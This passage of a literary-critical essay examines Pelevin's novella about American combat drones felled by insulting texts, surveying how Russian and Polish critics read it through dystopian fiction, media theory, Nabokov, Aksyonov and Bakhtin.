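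Much of the text supports the view that the satire is not mainly about machines. The drones fall because of the limits of American television. On the Russian side, the leaflets' remark about squirrels and wild boar, and the yawning videos, would be just as funny in a story without robots. Even the dying mind could be an unflattering joke about viewers, since it is a collective American intellect that emerges from television and immediately takes offence.

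But the plot wouldn't work with a human crew. A crew could laugh at the insult or fly on, and if the Pentagon staged a debate for the public, somebody could still leak the crew's real conversation. Pelevin needs a machine that makes the decision itself and produces the reasons separately. A satire of television would also have little need for Penrose. In its 2026 blurb, Eksmo promises readers a journey through the "electronic minds" of flying killers, though a blurb is weak evidence of what a book is about.

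Most of the jokes therefore come from television and officialdom, though the machine creates the situation that makes them possible. The satire targets ethical machines that earn trust by explaining themselves well. It mostly doesn't mock Arkin's kind, because the Freedom Liberator has no moral rules that could fail. To ridicule that kind too, Pelevin would have needed to write a drone that consults its rules and refuses to fire, with absurd results.

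## How Russian critics and scholars have read it

The first reviews came out in December 2010, and most of their headlines refer to something other than the drones. Martyn Ganin called his piece for the online culture magazine OpenSpace "I'll Call Myself Levitan", replacing Gantenbein in the Russian title of a Max Frisch novel with the hero of "Burning Bush". The news site Infox chose "Pineapples without Champagne", a joke about the poet Igor Severyanin, who published *Pineapples in Champagne* in 1915. Its reviewer seems to have preferred the irony of "The Shadow Contemplator", about a Russian guide in India. The *Izvestia* reviewer seems to have preferred "Thuggee", whose hero is a home-grown philosopher of evil.

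Two papers interested in Pelevin's politics were more receptive to the novella. *Moskovsky Komsomolets* ran an "Open Letter to the Writer Pelevin" on 13 December, and the weekly *Argumenty Nedeli* asked in a headline whether he should go into politics. Both seem to have read Pelevin as taking the phrase "information war" literally. That reading fits Skotenkov well, since his only weapon is a text, but it fits the drones less well because their television show kills nobody without a missile.

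The collection made the Big Book longlist, a step down for Pelevin, whose previous novel, *t*, had won third place in 2010. The collection came out about a year after *t*, and *S.N.U.F.F.* followed about a year later. Ganin took *S.N.U.F.F.* as a sign that Pelevin had burned out, though an admirer, Mekhti Ali, praised it as a philosophical novel that unmasks the present. In 2016 the critic Mark Lipovetsky complained about Pelevin's yearly books.

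The complaint has some force here, because the two novellas of the first part share a plot. But the speed also helped Pelevin get a satire about leaked military recordings into the shops eight months after the WikiLeaks helicopter video, while the subject was still topical. Polak defends him more generally in *Zabawa czy afekt*, finding behind the word games a keen observer who responds quickly to a changing world and wants to influence how his readers think and behave.

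### America as the totalitarian state

Academic critics have given the novella more attention than reviewers did. Kamratova places it in the tradition of the anti-utopia, Russian critics' usual term for a dystopia. The classic hero of such a book stands alone against the world. His enemies work on his mind and body, and in the end he dies or becomes one of them.

Kamratova's best parallels concern the ending. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, the One State performs a "Great Operation" that turns people into obedient slaves, and after it the narrator, D-503, resembles his former enemies. In George Orwell's *1984*, the Party insists on converting a dissident before it kills him. Skotenkov expects the same from the people he calls "al-ameriki", who plan to operate on his brain and then welcome him into their tribe. In Kamratova's reading, going over to the enemy is itself his execution.

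She adds Vladimir Nabokov's *Invitation to a Beheading*, in which Cincinnatus is sentenced to death for being opaque in a world where everyone else is transparent. He fits less well because he never joins his jailers, though they badger him to play along, and at the end he gets up from the block and walks away.

Kamratova mainly argues that Pelevin reverses the usual roles. The capitalist United States takes the place readers expect a communist state to occupy, and the Soviet Union becomes a lost paradise. An FSB man, whose service descends from the KGB, therefore fights totalitarianism and finally becomes its victim, whereas an older book would have made him the executioner. She suggests that this may be the only work with anti-utopian features to treat the Soviet Union this way.

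The prison scenes support the American half of the claim well, although the CIA may have forged them. The scenes outside the prison support it less well. D-503 and Orwell's Winston Smith are citizens of the states that crush them, and neither has anywhere else to live. Skotenkov goes to a foreign war to attack America, and when his own government recalls him, he goes home to his village. Until the CIA abducts him, he is more like a spy than a dissident.

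The paradise is harder to find in the novella. Kamratova's evidence includes the passage about Skotenkov's expulsion from "the magic garden of childhood". But this is only a guess by the American psychologists, who regard his feelings about the Soviet collapse as a disorder, and the biographer introduces it with "apparently". Even if they are right, the garden is his childhood, when he was too young to have known much about the country around him.

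Pelevin separates the two in the opening pages of the same book (Eksmo's 2026 edition). Levitan, the narrator of "Burning Bush", grows up by the sea in Odessa, in a bright, spacious flat from the late 1930s. He says that an "inexpressible Soviet horror" had soaked into every building of that period, but that his childhood was still happy. He adds that the sea was clean, though people at the time called it dirty. This is a fair description of nostalgia, in which the past seems better because something worse came later. The passage comes long before the scene in Skotenkov's garden.

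Kamratova also draws on Borges's "German Requiem", in which the Nazi zur Linde looks back on Germany's first victories and reflects that misfortune needs a lost paradise. She sees the Soviet Union as Skotenkov's equivalent. The parallel is plausible, but it weakens her conclusion, because Borges does not ask anyone to share zur Linde's longing for the Third Reich. A reader who accepts the comparison should distrust Skotenkov's paradise too.

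The novella also mocks Russia. Kamratova herself quotes the anti-code designers' comparison of a Russian's rights with a squirrel's. The designers want to hurt Skotenkov, and they expect the comparison to work because he already knows it is true. The Kremlin's panic over a revolution of drug addicts makes Russia look bad too.

Kamratova could reply that all this concerns Russia after the Soviet collapse, and that a miserable present makes the Soviet Union look better. That reply is reasonable for this novella, but it fails for the collection as a whole, because "Burning Bush" shows the rulers of this supposed paradise taking orders from a fake Satan. As Łaniewski recounts, Stalin has a red granite room built in the Kremlin, where he expects to receive Satan's orders. His security chief, Beria, hides a telephone membrane in the wall, and a former opera singer with the rank of major reads out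 Beria's messages in a satanic voice. The singer later escapes to America, and the CIA uses the line to direct one Soviet leader after another.

Polak sees Pelevin in general as a critic of many kinds of ideology, and this view suits the novella better than a reading that blames a single empire. Kamratova shows convincingly that Skotenkov's fate follows the pattern of a dystopia, but she doesn't show that Pelevin shares his hero's view of who built that dystopia.

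### Two empires

Łaniewski gives Russia and America equal treatment. He starts from French theory, particularly Jean-François Lyotard's argument that people in postmodern societies no longer trust the grand stories that once justified power. Empire is one of those stories, and in his reading Pelevin sets an American version against a Soviet one that becomes Russian, and each makes the other look ridiculous.

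He finds the same emptiness on both sides. In "Burning Bush", the president's own publicists present him as an idiot, while Russian tradition requires the media to show the country's rulers as worthy of respect. But in both countries the rulers look after their image, and the citizens have no influence on them. Skotenkov similarly calls his own country's system a typical case of "political postmodernism".

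Łaniewski uses the work of two sociologists to interpret the drones. Zygmunt Bauman observed in *Liquid Modernity* (2000) that rich countries had become reluctant to send ground troops to war. The Freedom Liberator is an extreme case of this, since it lets a society with peaceful principles kill people without any contact with them. Jean Baudrillard argued in *The Gulf War Did Not Take Place* (1991) that the war reached its distant audience as a television event. In the novella, according to Łaniewski, the drones' recordings go straight to the media, where they move millions of Americans. The voices on the recordings belong to two virtual pilots, who choose from millions of stored phrases. Their anguished speech about an almost impossible choice replaces a real soldier's request to put another round into the bastard in the ditch.

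Baudrillard's ideas fit this novella better than critical theory usually fits comic fiction, because he was writing about viewers who watched a war through a screen, and in Pelevin's story the screen is part of the weapon.

The best evidence that American power undoes itself is a part of the campaign that Łaniewski describes in some detail. After Oprah Winfrey's image replaces the virtual pilots, the drones are so moved by what they read in the desert that they drop humanitarian parcels, electronic equipment and brochures about American life. The more sentimental Skotenkov's texts are, the more presents they drop, until the gifts cause serious economic problems. The Americans then add Arnold Schwarzenegger and the rapper Eminem, and a single obscene, racist line about Slim Shady, Eminem's stage persona, freezes the system. Łaniewski's account also means that the Gallerix digest is not the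 only source for the celebrity hosts.

Łaniewski writes that the ordinary crashes happen because the system finds too many suitable emotional replies and freezes, whereas the more usual account is that it finds none and keeps searching. Either could overload a computer, but the usual account better explains why the Americans brought in famous hosts, who would be little use to a programme that already had too many good answers.

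His conclusion that imperial thinking is doomed to ridicule and self-destruction is half right. The novella ridicules it throughout, but neither empire falls. In the fuller version of the plot, the two governments settle their quarrel by trading leaflets for an agent, and both carry on. Skotenkov is the one who suffers for it, because one side withdraws him and the other kidnaps him.

### War as television

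In her article on the novella and *S.N.U.F.F.*, titled in English *Mass Media Manipulation Techniques as a Subject of Literary Reflection*, Bobyleva treats media technology as both a theme and a technique of Pelevin's. She looks for it in the plot, the structure and the references to other texts.

The structure of the mock biography supports her. The biographer assembles Skotenkov from quotations, much as the drone's media module assembles a debate from clips of old broadcasts. Čenys notes that he also draws on film, comparing Skotenkov to Vasily Shukshin in *The Red Snowball Tree*, a Soviet film about a released convict, and to Toshiro Mifune in Akira Kurosawa's *Red Beard*.

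*S.N.U.F.F.*, whose title stands for "Special Newsreel/Universal Feature Film", takes the connection between killing and filming further. The film industry of a rich city floating in the sky depends on wars with the poor country below. Damilola Karpov's flying camera is armed, so he can help to start a battle and then film it. The Americans in "The Zenith Codes" add television to an existing war to make it acceptable, whereas war in *S.N.U.F.F.* would have little point if nobody wanted the footage.

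The later novel also brings back the human operator. Karpov works from home, like the American crews of 2010, but he shows no sign of WikiLeaks syndrome. He has little reason to fear a leak, since his employers sell his recordings. Within a year, Pelevin had imagined two ways to deal with an embarrassing video. In the novella the drone produces a respectable one, and in the novel the public is no longer embarrassed by what it sees.

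Magun connects Skotenkov's side of this war with a pattern in Pelevin's fiction. Pelevin's fictional worlds often turn out to be the deliberate work of a creator who resembles a spin doctor, and a symbolic weapon, a formula directed against such a world, brings it down. The zenith codes are a modest example because they destroy aircraft one at a time, while the television world that produced the aircraft survives.

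### Nabokov, Aksyonov and Bakhtin

Two scholars have compared the death of the drones to Nabokov's story "Ultima Thule". In the story, a man named Adam Falter learns the ultimate truth in a hotel room, and another character marvels that the "bomb of truth" exploding inside him did not kill him. Čenys compares this to the fighter's claim that the steel birds will see the truth and die. Kamratova, whose article Čenys does not list among his sources, makes the same comparison and adds that both writers use the image of a difficult birth. Nabokov's narrator likens Falter's screams to those of a woman in hard labour, though one with a man's voice and a giant in her womb, and Pelevin likens the birth of the drone's mind to a forced delivery. Finding both resemblances in the same scene is persuasive, though either alone could be chance. Kamratova also notes that Pelevin had used "Ultima Thule" before,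 in *Chapayev and Void* and two short stories.

The echo is also a joke, because Falter's truth stays grand only as long as he refuses to reveal it. Skotenkov's supposed truth is written on the ground in large letters and is about hamburgers and hedge funds.

Kamratova's other parallels vary in strength. A weaker one connects the code that calls censorship a skeleton with descriptions of three characters: D-503 feels his ribs as iron bars that leave his heart no room, Cincinnatus's chest resembles the bars of his cell, and Falter looks as if someone had taken his bones out. Writers could compare ribs to a cage without having read one another. A stronger parallel involves *Serenity of the Sirins*, a film Pelevin invents about Russian paedophiles who terrorise a small town in the Midwest. The title imitates *The Silence of the Lambs*, and Sirin was the pen name of the young Nabokov, who later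 wrote *Lolita*.

She also proposes a Soviet source, Vasily Aksyonov's "The Steel Bird" (1965), a satire on utopian ideas and the Soviet system. Its hero, Veniamin Popenkov, is a combination of man, bird and fighter plane. His surname resembles Skotenkov's, and a future neighbour calls him a little rat, while the CIA calls Skotenkov "rat-catcher". These resemblances would prove little on their own, and "steel bird" is an ordinary phrase for an aircraft. The strongest detail is that Popenkov's neighbours, hearing something dark pass overhead with a jet's whistle, regret that they have no anti-aircraft gun. The Russian adjective for "anti-aircraft" is also in Pelevin's title, which may allude to that missing gun.

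Čenys argues that the Nabokov references bind the collection into a single work. He considers their position as well as their number, giving more weight to a quotation at the start or end of a text than to one in passing. This works well for "Burning Bush", which opens with an echo of Nabokov's novel *The Defense*. There is less evidence in "The Zenith Codes", mainly "Ultima Thule" and the sentence from *Ada* about unhappy families.

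Čenys's other suggestion is more useful for this novella. He calls it the most Bakhtinian in the book and even thinks that Bakhtin's theory of speech genres is its real hero. The cryptodiscourse lectures work only loosely as a parody of that theory, because a diplomat's hidden demand for clean boots is closer to a coded message than to a genre. But Bakhtin also held that every utterance responds to earlier ones and expects a response. Čenys doesn't extend his reading beyond the lectures, though this idea describes the drone better than the diplomats, because a person can leave an insult unanswered and the drone's media module has to respond.

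### The drones reach the back cover

Scholars still sometimes write little about the novella. Osmukhina's February 2026 article on myth in the collection gives it little more than a sentence, about its similarity to "Burning Bush". She argues that Pelevin reduces gods and devils to public-relations techniques, and she takes the "mechanisms" in the titles of the book's two parts to mean ordinary people with programmed minds. The novella could have supported her argument, since its mechanisms are actual machines with a public-relations department and its fighters see God's eye in a triangle of graffiti. Łaniewski reports that the fighters also call the inscriptions suras, after the chapters of the Quran.

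Eksmo's blurb for the 2023 edition used only the line about *War and Peace*. In 2026 the publisher added the drones and their "electronic minds" to the blurb and put the book in a series called "Main Trend". The new blurb does not mention Ukraine, but by then Russian readers had spent years hearing about drones in the news, and some had heard them overhead. Levitan, whose name was in Ganin's 2010 headline, appears only in the blurb's last sentence, as a god who works for the secret services.
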